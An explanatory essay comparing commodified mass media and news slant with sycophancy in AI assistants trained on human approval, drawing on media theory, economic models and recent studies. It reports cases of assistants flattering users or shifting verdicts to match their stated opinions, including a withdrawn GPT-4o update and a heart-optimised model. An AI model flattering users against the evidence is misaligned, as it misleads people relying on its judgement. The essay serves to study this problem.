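# Commodified mass media as a precedent for sycophancy in AI assistants tuned on user approval

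## What is being compared

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude tend to agree with their users, and to praise them, more than the facts warrant, which researchers call sycophancy. The companies that build these assistants train them partly on which answers people liked. This practice can be compared to making news and entertainment for an audience's approval. Media scholars and economists have argued for decades that aiming for approval changes what gets made. Media scholars call the wider process commodification, which means turning something that people value for its own sake into a product shaped by what sells.

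*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) presents two invented newspaper reports of a US Bureau of Labor Statistics announcement that unemployment has risen from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. One, headlined "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate but leaves out the old one, quotes a Harvard economist who blames the administration, and carries a photograph of a long line for unemployment benefits. The other, "Turnaround in Sight", mentions a rise of just 0.2 percent, leaves out the level, and quotes a stock market strategist who thinks it a good time to invest. Neither contains a false statement. A newspaper would do well to print the first if its readers dislike the government and the second if they support it. Slant is the gap between what the evidence shows and what a newspaper reports when its editors select or shade facts to suit the audience.

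Suppose a woman gives an assistant her business plan for a café and mentions that she is about to put her savings into it. The assistant calls the plan strong. A man submits the same plan, but says that his brother-in-law wants him to invest and that he would welcome a reason to refuse. The assistant calls it weak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked five assistants of the time to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, first with no hint of the user's opinion and then with a line claiming that the user liked the text, disliked it or had written it. Comments on the same text grew warmer when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and colder when the user claimed to dislike it.

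### How commercial media earn their money

A commercial publisher or broadcaster can sell to both audiences and advertisers. Audiences pay for copies, subscriptions and cinema tickets. Advertisers pay to reach those audiences, and they generally pay more when the audience is large or has money to spend. A radio station may charge its listeners nothing and earn all its money from advertising. Mullainathan and Shleifer report a common view among non-economists who study the media that private outlets supply a great deal of entertainment, even inside the news, because they want to sell newspapers, programmes and advertising space.

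Both kinds of income depend on how people respond, so media firms count responses. Circulation figures, broadcast ratings and clicks measure engagement, meaning attention and use. An editor deciding whether to keep a column can look up these figures, but nobody publishes a weekly figure for how well the column informed its readers. Advertisers, however, value some readers more than others. *Partisan Bias in Economic News* (Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder, 2010) mentions earlier work by Larcinese on British newspapers' tendency to over-supply news that interests the audiences advertisers value most.

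### How developers make an assistant

An assistant starts out as a language model, a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to improve its predictions on an enormous amount of text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), which covers a version of Claude, gives the amount as more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words and fragments of words. A pretrained model can continue a business plan convincingly, but it doesn't reliably answer questions about one.

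In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of good answers so that it habitually answers in a similar way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these examples as "ideal responses written by humans or existing models".

Then the developers collect preference data, records of which of two or more responses people chose. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes one public collection in which paid crowd workers pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves, and another, Chatbot Arena, in which real users vote on an open website. People cannot judge every response during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how well people would like the response.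 In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

Whether people like an answer is seldom the only thing that counts towards its score. OpenAI says its reward signals depend on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. Anthropic aimed the later training of its 2026 model Claude Opus 5 at the values in a document it calls a constitution, though it also engages crowd workers for "preference selection". Some of the judges that score answers are AI systems, as Sharma and colleagues noted in 2023.

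Companies keep collecting approval signals, which are users' or raters' expressions of liking for a response, after an assistant is in use. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a few users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use the model. It has also used thumbs ratings in training. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic.

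In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would add a heart to a response, which users do for about one message in a thousand. The team combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 percent more hearts than the version that gave them none. Its tone also became more positive and "bubbly". When the team optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

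Approval influences an AI assistant at more than one point in its development. Crowd workers' choices shape the reward model, users' heart or thumb ratings can do the same, and trials on live users help a company decide which model to release. The live trials look most like media practice, since a television network also tries a programme on an audience and keeps it if the ratings stay high enough.

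### What counts as sycophancy

The word "sycophant" comes from the Greek for "fig" and "to show". *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Athenian rules on the export of figs, where it came to mean someone who used false accusations for personal advantage. In modern English, a sycophant flatters the powerful for personal gain. An AI assistant has no career to advance, and *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) follows most recent research in treating AI sycophancy as a pattern in model outputs, without assuming a motive.

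Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. A sycophantic assistant agrees with, validates or praises a user when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. If the café plan is sound, saying so is good service, even if it pleases the owner. So is respecting a real preference or acknowledging that someone has had a bad week.

Sycophancy is distinct from politeness and warmth. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who likes a poem that the assistant would otherwise judge to be poor. The assistant can avoid sycophancy by saying that it understands the appeal but sees serious flaws, or by calling the poem bad and the user wrong to like it. Claiming to like the poem, with or without kind words, is sycophantic because the assistant gives up its own judgement. Courtesy and deference vary independently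 in this example, though they often occur together in real conversations.

Sycophancy differs from plain error in its cause. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with hallucination, the production of statements with no basis in reality or in the available data. An assistant is simply mistaken if it tells everyone that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but sycophantic if it says so only to people who already believe it. A single reply will rarely show which has happened, so many experiments change the user's stated opinion while asking the same question. The paper also points out that a sycophantic reply can be accurate. An assistant that lists the real strengths of the café plan but omits the rent has done roughly what "Turnaround in Sight" did with the unemployment rate.

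Requested praise is a harder case. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in AI, excuses flattery if the user explicitly asked for it, for instance by telling the assistant to be a "hype person". Under Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definition, the request alone would probably not excuse the flattery, because their grading also considers whether the user's claim is valid and how much is at stake.

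Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for many different behaviours. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered open agreement with a checkable mistake, while only one covered subtle deference to a user's abilities. They then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94 percent of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less about which behaviours count as sycophantic. The statistical reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect consistency between experts. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference through tone or the avoidance of criticism averaged only 0.21.

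Sycophancy rankings can reverse depending on which behaviour is measured. Ye and colleagues cite two benchmarks. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on the one that measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic on the one that measures validation and indirectness in personal advice.

Some measures of sycophancy may also count politeness as deference. Isley and colleagues took human comments that told people they were in the wrong and had a model rewrite them to sound more open to the other person's view. The rewritten comments kept the verdict in 97.9 percent of cases but scored as markedly more sycophantic on four common indicators. Batzner and colleagues report that none of the measures they reviewed involves asking people whether a response seems sycophantic to them. They suggest that researchers who have not asked this use a plainer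 term, such as "agreeableness bias".

Inappropriate agreement is the most useful sense of sycophancy for a comparison with the media. Slant is a gap between the evidence and the report, and inappropriate agreement is a similar gap between the answer a case calls for and the answer the user gets. A friendly tone creates no such gap. Anthropic has used a fairly similar test on real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to an Anthropic passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, an automatic classifier checked whether Claude would push back, hold its position when challenged, speak frankly and keep praise in proportion to merit. The classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations, with higher rates for relationships (25 percent) and spirituality (38 percent). A test that also counted warmth would presumably have found more.

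### The argument, premise by premise

The case for treating commercial media as a precedent comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. Media producers kept whatever raised a measure of audience response, such as sales, ratings or clicks.
2. That measure departs from what makes the product valuable, such as the accuracy of news.
3. So the content changed in a predictable direction, towards what audiences already liked or believed.
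4. Developers select assistants on a measure of the same kind, the approval signal.
5. Nothing in the conversational form cancels the effect.

Therefore assistants will drift towards what pleases their users.

The argument doesn't depend on anyone intending to flatter. An editor who drops unpopular columns and keeps popular ones will end up with a more pleasing newspaper, even if she only wants to keep it in business. RLHF likewise makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of responses that score well, whatever the reason for their scores.

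The argument depends heavily on premise 2, because if audience response tracked value exactly, selecting on it would just make the product better. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of the news market, newspapers do not slant if readers want only information, but begin to slant once readers also enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed. The same condition is implicit in the word "pleases" in the conclusion. A café owner who wants to know whether she will lose her savings may be best pleased by a blunt answer, and an assistant that drifted towards pleasing her would become more blunt. Sycophancy follows only if people reward unwarranted agreement often enough to affect the measure. In a survey of experts by Ye and colleagues, about 75 percent agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses, and 89 percent agreed that RLHF or similar preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy. These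 are informed opinions that the survey did not test.

Premise 4 uses the phrase "of the same kind" loosely. Newspaper readers spend their own money, while crowd workers are paid to choose between two answers to a question they may not have asked. The separate rewards for correctness and safety also have no counterpart in circulation figures. Their closest equivalent in a newsroom is perhaps the professional standards that let an editor resist the sales department for a while.

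On premise 5, conversation could both worsen sycophancy and help users counter it. Du and colleagues observe that an assistant usually flatters one person in private, with no bystander to object, whereas anyone can buy a newspaper and complain about it. But a user can also ask the assistant for the case against her plan, which a newspaper reader cannot do.

A precedent can help investigators decide which mechanism to look for. The history of commercial media gives good reason to check whether raters favour agreement, whether training amplifies that preference, and whether live feedback adds to it. It cannot establish that this mechanism operates in assistants, because similar results can have different causes. A newspaper that printed "Recession Fears Grow", for example, might have been pleasing its owner rather than its readers. Larcinese and colleagues counted stories on economic topics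 published in about 140 US newspapers between 1996 and 2005. Papers that tended to endorse Democrats gave relatively more coverage to high unemployment under a Republican president than under a Democratic one. This pattern followed the politics of owners and editors, and readers' politics made no significant difference. Coverage of the budget deficit followed readers' politics instead.

The cause of an assistant's flattery is similarly uncertain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examine three possible sources: human preference data, the grading instructions that developers give to AI judges, and personalisation, which adapts responses to one user based on a profile, memory or earlier conversation. Only the first is directly analogous to audience ratings.

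Evidence about what users want can be ambiguous too. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants used either a standard chatbot or a more sycophantic version, then chose whether to keep it for a future task. If anything, they liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. This may mean that people do not reward flattery, in which case the argument from the media fails for assistants. It is also what one would expect if companies had already tuned their models to the amount of flattery that users like, since the researchers caution that they tested only an increase over what the standard chatbot offered.

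## How selling culture changes it: the culture industry and its critics

Chatbots may have helped to form the tastes of the people who use them, so those people's approval is an uncertain guide to what they would otherwise have wanted. Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, German philosophers in exile in the United States, raised a similar difficulty about cinema and radio audiences in *The Culture Industry* (1944). They treated film, radio, jazz and magazines as one system for producing standardised goods, and they denied that the popularity of those goods excused them. They agreed that producers keep what sells, but they expected this to lead to sameness, whereas sycophancy moves content towards whatever a particular person wants to hear.

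### Standardised songs and films

Adorno and Horkheimer complained that anyone could tell from the start of a film how it would end. Screenwriters filled the middle with stock incidents, such as a hero's brief disgrace or his defiance of a spoilt heiress. They could use any of these incidents in any film, because none of them affected the overall plan.

Three years earlier, Adorno's *On Popular Music* had made the case more precisely for hit songs. A chorus had thirty-two bars and a range of one octave and one note. Songs came in recognised types, including mother songs, nonsense songs and laments for a lost girl. A composer could put unusual harmonies in the middle, but each part had to begin and end in the standard way, so the listener always came back to something familiar. Adorno argued that the opening of a hit's chorus could be swapped with the opening of countless others, whereas the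 second theme in the introduction to Beethoven's Seventh Symphony would mean little outside its place in the piece. He granted that many hits had harder melodies than Haydn's and a wider range of chords, so his complaint was not that they were simple.

Car makers standardise partly to save money, but a song in an unusual form costs no more to write, so Adorno explained the standardisation of songs by imitation. When one song succeeded, songwriters produced hundreds like it, and the most successful patterns became standards. Large companies then took over these standards and shut out songs that broke them. The earlier, competitive stage is a fairly clean case of selection on audience response, while the later stage also requires a few companies with the power to exclude.

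Adorno and Horkheimer observed that a practised listener can guess from the first notes of a standardised hit song what is coming, and feels flattered when it comes. The composer knows nothing about him, and everyone else who has learned the pattern gets the same small reward. Film studios also flattered their audiences. They kept out unusual faces such as Greta Garbo's, which assured people that they were all right as they were.

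Producers made different products for different people. Studios made A films and B films, magazines sold at several prices, and research departments divided consumers by income into red, green and blue areas on their charts. Companies expected each person to choose the product made for his type. Adorno and Horkheimer thought the differences were largely illusory, like those between Chrysler's cars and General Motors'.

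Adorno used the term pseudo-individualisation for sameness that companies present as personal choice. Jazz musicians still improvised, for example, but within a framework so rigid that their improvisations had become standard devices with their own names. Publicity agents then flattered fans with what looked like a glimpse behind the scenes. Adorno traced the practice partly to listeners wanting music that caught their attention but also sounded natural, which for most Americans meant following the conventions of nursery rhymes and hymns. The 1944 essay gives the example of a film star whose hair curls over one eye to prove her originality, and compares such differences to those between Yale locks, which vary by fractions of a millimetre.

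Adorno and Horkheimer rejected the industry's defence that it gave people what they wanted. They described a "circle of manipulation and retroactive need", in which companies supply uniform goods, people get used to them and ask for more, and the companies cite that demand as their reason for making them. They therefore considered public favour "a part of the system and not an excuse for it". Adorno later explained that they dropped the phrase "mass culture" from their drafts because it suggested a kind of modern folk art that arose from the masses themselves, whereas they believed that companies planned these products from above.

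### The audience as the product

Adorno and Horkheimer noted that people could hear Toscanini conduct on American radio for free and without advertising breaks, because the profits of car and soap manufacturers kept the stations going.

Dallas Smythe, a Canadian political economist, built a theory on this arrangement in a 1977 essay, *Communications: Blindspot of Western Marxism*. He argued that commercial broadcasters' real product is the audience, which they sell to advertisers. Programmes attract people and keep them watching, much as bars once offered free lunches to attract customers who would buy drinks. More contentiously, Smythe also argued that audiences do unpaid work for advertisers by learning which brands to want.

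If Smythe was right, a high rating measures how large an audience a station has to sell to advertisers. It shows that people stayed tuned in, but it is weak evidence that they thought the programme was good. His theory fits free radio and television better than cinema, where viewers buy tickets, and it applies to AI assistants only to the extent that advertisers pay for them.

### Teenagers on MTV

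*The Merchants of Cool*, a 2001 documentary in the PBS series *Frontline*, is about the trade in teenagers' attention. Its presenter, the writer Douglas Rushkoff, looked at how the music channel MTV studied its viewers. Researchers visited teenagers at home, went through their wardrobes and record collections, and asked about their lives. Other companies hired "cool hunters" to find the few young people whose style the rest would soon copy.

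Rushkoff argued that the teenagers who then appeared on screen were cruder than the ones the researchers had met. He described two stock characters. The "mook" was a loud, vulgar young man who refused to grow up, and the "midriff" was a girl who treated her sexual appeal as her main source of power. Teenagers imitated both, sometimes in front of MTV's cameras at spring break parties, and the channel could take the imitation as evidence of what teenagers were like.

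The soft drink brand Sprite paid young people to fill a New York ballroom for a hip-hop event. The performers got exposure, MTV got cheap programming, and Sprite got an association with hip-hop. The artists may have played the same music they would have played elsewhere, but Sprite had changed the audience, who were there partly because the sponsor wanted viewers at home to see them.

This is close to the circle that Adorno and Horkheimer described, though the executives studied their viewers closely rather than simply imposing a taste on them. They kept what sold, exaggerated it and broadcast the result. They also had to keep looking for new material, because a style lost its appeal once everyone could buy it. The film is weaker evidence of an effect on teenagers, because Rushkoff chose striking cases and had no comparison group of teenagers who never watched MTV.

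### Objections to the account

Many media scholars object that Adorno and Horkheimer treated audiences as passive. Stuart Hall, a British cultural theorist, argued in the 1970s that producers encode a meaning in a programme but cannot control how viewers decode it. Some viewers accept the intended meaning, some reject it, and many accept it in general while making exceptions for their own situation. A worker might agree with a news report that wage restraint is good for the country and still go on strike for better pay.

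Ien Ang tested a similar idea in the Netherlands in the early 1980s. She placed an advertisement in a women's magazine asking readers why they liked or disliked the American soap opera *Dallas*, and received 42 letters. Some fans found the characters' emotions true to life, however unlikely the plots were. Others watched ironically and enjoyed mocking the show. Janice Radway's *Reading the Romance* (1984) studies a group of American women who bought romance novels on the advice of the same bookseller. Many of them valued reading as time that their husbands and children could not claim.

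These studies are strong evidence against the idea that a standard product produces a standard response. They are much weaker evidence that the products themselves varied, since viewers who interpreted *Dallas* differently were still watching the same programme. Radway herself worried that the novels might reconcile women to the marriages that reading gave them a rest from. Adorno and Horkheimer had also noticed that entertainment could provide this kind of rest, and wrote of the housewife who finds refuge in the dark of the cinema, where she can sit unwatched for a few hours.

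Another objection is that the account assumes a standard of authentic culture without justifying it. Adorno judged hit songs against Beethoven's treatment of themes, a test they were bound to fail. *Dialectic of Pop* instead presents pop as a distinct artistic form with its own way of making works out of sound. On that view, a thirty-two-bar chorus could be a convention like the sonnet. Adorno knew this comparison from a 1939 songwriting manual and rejected it because he thought the manual wrongly treated mechanical patterns as strict artistic forms.

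A defender of Adorno and Horkheimer can drop their ranking of Beethoven over jazz and keep their claim about selling. They accepted that even the purest works had always been goods for sale, and pointed out that Beethoven was a stubborn businessman. They complained that saleability had become the only purpose. The objection to their ranking also matters less for an assistant's work on factual questions, such as whether a café can cover its rent, than for work such as poems, where people may reasonably disagree about what is bland.

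The account is also hard to falsify, because Adorno and Horkheimer held that the industry formed the tastes of people who enjoyed its products and also taught the feeble resistance of those who rebelled. When Orson Welles broke the rules of film-making, they called his departures calculated exceptions that confirmed the system. Adorno had already disagreed with colleagues on an American radio research project about how to treat listeners' reactions. According to *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination*, his view that supposedly spontaneous reactions were preconditioned was one of the main points that divided him from the group.

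If researchers can reinterpret any audience reaction to fit Adorno and Horkheimer's theory of the culture industry, no audience survey could count against it. Adorno and Horkheimer also expected goods made for approval to become alike, which is easier to test because researchers can compare the goods without deciding whether anyone's enjoyment is genuine.

### Do assistants give the same answers?

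In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests with many possible good answers, such as a request for a motto or a metaphor. They gave 100 of these to 25 language models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. A separate program then converted each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score, which is near 1 when the texts are nearly equivalent and near 0 when they have little in common.

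A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of another Chinese model, Qwen, produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

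The comparison with unrelated requests makes these numbers look more dramatic than they are, because any two descriptions of the same phone case will share a subject and some vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one metaphor likening time to a river and another likening it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a request does not explain all of their similarity.

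It is still unclear whether people would give more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 percent of the answers included a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody had collected a matched set of human answers. The team ran a small pilot with crowd workers but set it aside because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. They concluded that the published evidence does not establish the hivemind, but they did not rule it out.

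Evidence that compares models with humans suggests that model output is more uniform. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on variety in model output, describes a study of growing collections of essays. Each further essay added less that was new, and the decline was faster for model-written essays than for human ones. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94 percent of calls. But in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models varied more than the material they were supposed to match.

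Users can also change the result, as telephone callers could but radio listeners could not. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request, such as by telling the model it was a poet known for startling images, made the answers measurably more varied. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

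### Does approval cause the sameness?

The culture industry is a precedent for uniform assistants only if approval helps make them uniform. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found a way this could happen. They suspected that raters prefer familiar text, since psychologists have shown that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust what is easy to read. They measured familiarity by the probability that a pretrained model gives to a text, which is higher for conventional wording.

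The team took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating, but raters tended to find the more conventional one more helpful. The team expressed this preference as a weight, α, which would be zero if familiarity made no difference. The weight was 0.57 when they measured familiarity with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

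They then worked out what such a preference does in training. Leaving out a noise term, they wrote the reward for an answer as

reward = quality + α × log(probability under the pretrained model).

RLHF balances this reward against a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. With penalty strength β, the trained model's probabilities for answers of equal quality are proportional to the pretrained model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β. When α is positive, that power is greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common.

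Suppose a pretrained model has only two jokes about coffee, both equally good, and tells the first 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the odds in favour of the first joke are raised to the power of 6. They rise from 1.5 to about 11.4, so the trained model tells that joke about 92 percent of the time. These values are only an illustration. The measured weights use average probability per token, so they cannot go straight into a formula for whole answers.

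This resembles what Adorno said about music that sounds natural because listeners have known its conventions since childhood. It also shows how a mild shared preference can lead to a very narrow product. Reward models may narrow the output further if they score answers as though everyone had the same taste. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a set and found that reward models' scores matched the average rating less well when the raters disagreed.

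But much of the sameness appears before developers use any approval signal. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) examined open models at successive stages of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, the average similarity between answers to the same request was already above 0.7 for most requests, and later preference training raised it only modestly. That threshold is weak evidence by itself, since Schaeffer and colleagues found similar scores for answers with different ideas. The team's experiments with metaphors are stronger evidence because they counted the ideas directly.

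In one of these, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on about a thousand examples, including a single metaphor that compared time to a sandwich. The model still compared time to other things, and used a river in 48 percent of its answers. It needed five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor to learn it, but one copy was enough to strengthen a comparison it already tended to make. The team also tested pretrained models without fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 completed a plain opening with varied metaphors for time, including a rubber band and a worm. When the opening began "Sure! Happy to help", 87 percent of its metaphors were about rivers.

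The river was therefore available in ordinary human writing before any rater voted for it. Approval can strengthen such a habit, but how much seems to differ between models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites one study in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety and preference training reduced it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the largest loss of variety comes at different stages of training in different model families. Some habits have a more direct source. Researchers traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining. The model imitated a pattern, as in Adorno's history of the hit song, but the pattern did not first have to succeed with an audience.

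### Sameness and flattery

The culture industry account explains blandness better than it explains flattery. Even if approval caused all of this sameness, that would not explain why an assistant calls a café plan strong when the owner submits it and weak when a reluctant investor does. A fully standardised assistant would give both the same answer. Sharma and colleagues found in an experiment that assistants' comments on the same text changed with what the user claimed to think of it.

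Companies sorted consumers into types, marked as red, green and blue areas on research charts, and made something for each. Defenders of the culture industry might point to this variety, but Adorno and Horkheimer insisted that the differences between the products were superficial. When an AI assistant gives two opposite verdicts on the same café plan, the difference is substantive, because one of them may cost the owner her savings.

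Pseudo-individuality better describes personal touches that conceal a standard service. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to learn users' preferences by asking questions. On the same medical reasoning task, it asked eight users the same three questions in the same order, although they included an artist, a doctor and an engineer and wanted different things from an explanation. Generic praise works similarly. The Meta model that signed off by sending love needed no information about the reader, just as a film studio could tell viewers they were all right as they were without knowing them.

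Inappropriate agreement requires some information about the user, if only an opinion in the prompt. A preference for familiar text might still contribute to it, because Zhang and colleagues' formula uses the probability of an answer given the prompt, and the prompt may include the user's opinion. If people usually reply to an opinion by agreeing with it, agreement will be the more familiar response, and raters who like familiar text will tend to reward it. Zhang and colleagues' test cannot show whether this happens, because both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt. Researchers could test it directly by keeping the two answers fixed, reversing the user's opinion and checking whether the raters changed their choice.

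## Why news is slanted toward its readers

Slant resembles sycophancy more closely than the sameness of hit songs does, because slant depends on what the reader already believes. Economists have two main explanations for it. In the confirmation model, readers enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed, so newspapers profit by confirming them. In the reputation model, readers want only the truth but trust a newspaper more when it agrees with them, so newspapers agree with them to look reliable.

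### Readers who enjoy confirmation

Mullainathan and Shleifer built the confirmation model around a reader with two dislikes. He dislikes slant, because working out what really happened from a shaded report takes effort. He also dislikes news that contradicts him. Let d stand for the evidence about the economy, with positive numbers for good news and negative numbers for bad. Let b stand for the reader's belief on the same scale, and n for what the newspaper prints. The reader's satisfaction is then

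satisfaction = value of reading news − χ(n − d)² − φ(n − b)² − price.

The weight χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ measures how much he dislikes contradiction. The gaps are squared, so doubling one makes it four times as unpleasant.

A newspaper with no rival can charge whatever the reader thinks it is worth, so it earns most by printing the version that satisfies him most. That version is

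n = [φ/(χ + φ)]b + [χ/(χ + φ)]d,

a weighted average of his belief and the evidence.

Suppose the reader thinks the economy is improving (b = +1), the evidence shows an equally large decline (d = −1), and he minds slant and contradiction equally (χ = φ = 1). The newspaper then prints a mixed report (n = 0), which reduces his satisfaction by 2 units. An honest report would reduce it by 4, all from contradiction, and a report that agreed with him completely would also reduce it by 4, all from slant. If he minded contradiction three times as much as slant, the newspaper would report a modest improvement (n = +0.5). If he didn't mind contradiction at all, it would report the full decline.

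Even a reader who expects no change (b = 0) gets a muted report of −0.5, because he would rather not change his mind.

### What a second newspaper changes

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, if all readers share a belief, a second newspaper makes the news cheaper but no more accurate. A newspaper that printed a less satisfying version would lose its readers, so both print the same slanted report and undercut each other until the price falls to zero, the model's assumed cost of producing a copy. Adding more newspapers doesn't change this. Mullainathan and Shleifer expected readers to agree in this way on subjects like crime and foreign countries. In an interview about the model, Mullainathan said a person could follow both liberal and conservative media on such topics and still miss some of the facts.

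Competition has a different effect when readers disagree. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly between −1 and +1, and the evidence is again −1. A single newspaper slants its report toward a belief of 0 and prints −0.5. Two rivals slant theirs toward −1.5 and +1.5, which are 50% further from the middle than the most extreme readers' beliefs. One prints −1.25, which is more pessimistic than the evidence, and the other prints +0.25, which is too optimistic even for the most optimistic reader, who would have liked 0 best.

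The rival newspapers move so far apart because distance lets them charge more. Mullainathan compares them to ice-cream sellers on a long beach. Two sellers who both stand in the middle can compete only on price. If they move towards opposite ends, each can charge more to the swimmers nearby, who don't want to walk to the other. A newspaper that moves outwards loses some readers in the middle, but up to a point the higher price more than makes up for the loss.

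A reader who buys both papers can often undo the slant, because newspapers in the model slant by leaving facts out. The optimistic paper omits bad facts that the pessimistic one prints, and vice versa for good facts. For example, neither "Recession Fears Grow" nor "Turnaround in Sight" gives the old unemployment rate, but anyone who read both could work it out.

This remedy fails when both papers lean the same way, because the more slanted one then adds nothing. Papers always lean the same way when their readers share a belief, and they can also do so when readers disagree but the news is extreme. If the evidence in the example were −2, the rivals would print −0.25 and −1.75, and both would make the economy look better than it was. The model also assumes that too few people read both papers to influence what either prints.

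These results also assume that owners care only about profit, that newspapers omit facts but never invent them, and that both papers have the same facts and use similar rules for choosing which to drop. The result about extremes also requires rivals to settle their slant before they set prices. Without price competition, the only incentive left in the model is to move towards the middle, where newspapers gain readers, so the result applies better to papers that people pay for than to free websites.

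### Readers who want only the truth

In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) showed that newspapers may slant their reports even if no reader enjoys slanted news. In their example, a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably suspect that the paper has poor information or poor judgement. The paper may therefore hesitate to print the story even if its editors believe it.

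An invented example shows why the suspicion is rational. Suppose readers think there is a 70 percent chance that the economy is improving. They consider their newspaper equally likely to be an expert one, which is always right, or an ordinary one, which is right 80 percent of the time. They expect an expert paper to report improvement 70 percent of the time, but an honest ordinary paper to do so only 62 percent of the time, because its errors bring its reports closer to an even split. A report of improvement therefore raises their estimate of the chance that the paper is expert from 50 to 53 percent, and a report of decline lowers it to 44 percent.

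An ordinary newspaper can protect its reputation by sometimes reporting improvement when its evidence points to decline. If readers never find out what really happened, it will do this until it reports improvement as often as an expert paper would. With θ for readers' confidence in improvement and π for the ordinary paper's accuracy, the share of its findings of decline that it misreports is

(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π].

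In the example, this comes to about 21 percent. If readers were only 60 percent confident, it would be about 9 percent. The formula describes the most informative of several possible outcomes, so slant could do more damage than this.

Readers gain nothing from the slant and would pay more for an honest paper. But an ordinary newspaper cannot win their trust by being honest on its own, because its accurate reports of decline look like mistakes. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that if expert papers are rare, forcing newspapers to report honestly would benefit publishers and leave readers no worse off. In the confirmation model, the same rule would take away something readers enjoy.

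### Why independent evidence helps

In the reputation model, a newspaper that misreports risks readers later learning the truth and concluding that it isn't an expert paper. The more likely readers are to learn the truth, the less the paper misreports, and above a certain likelihood it reports honestly.

Weather forecasters fit this prediction. Studies that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite found that when forecasters give a 20 percent chance of rain, it rains about 20 percent of the time. But people also act on forecasts, so they may care more about their accuracy. Sport is a better test, because fans have strong feelings and usually little at stake. Gentzkow and Shapiro examined *New York Times* sports editors' predictions for American football games from 1994 to 2000, allowing for the betting odds. The editors showed no general favouritism towards the two New York teams. They picked the Giants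 more often than average and the Jets less often.

A rival newspaper can show readers that a story was wrong, just as the weather shows them that a forecast was wrong. A rival that wants to protect its own reputation will report the truth once it knows it, and with more rivals, more readers will see the correction. This works only if the outlets have separate owners. If one company owns them all and readers judge them together, the sister papers will confirm the original story, and adding outlets makes no difference.

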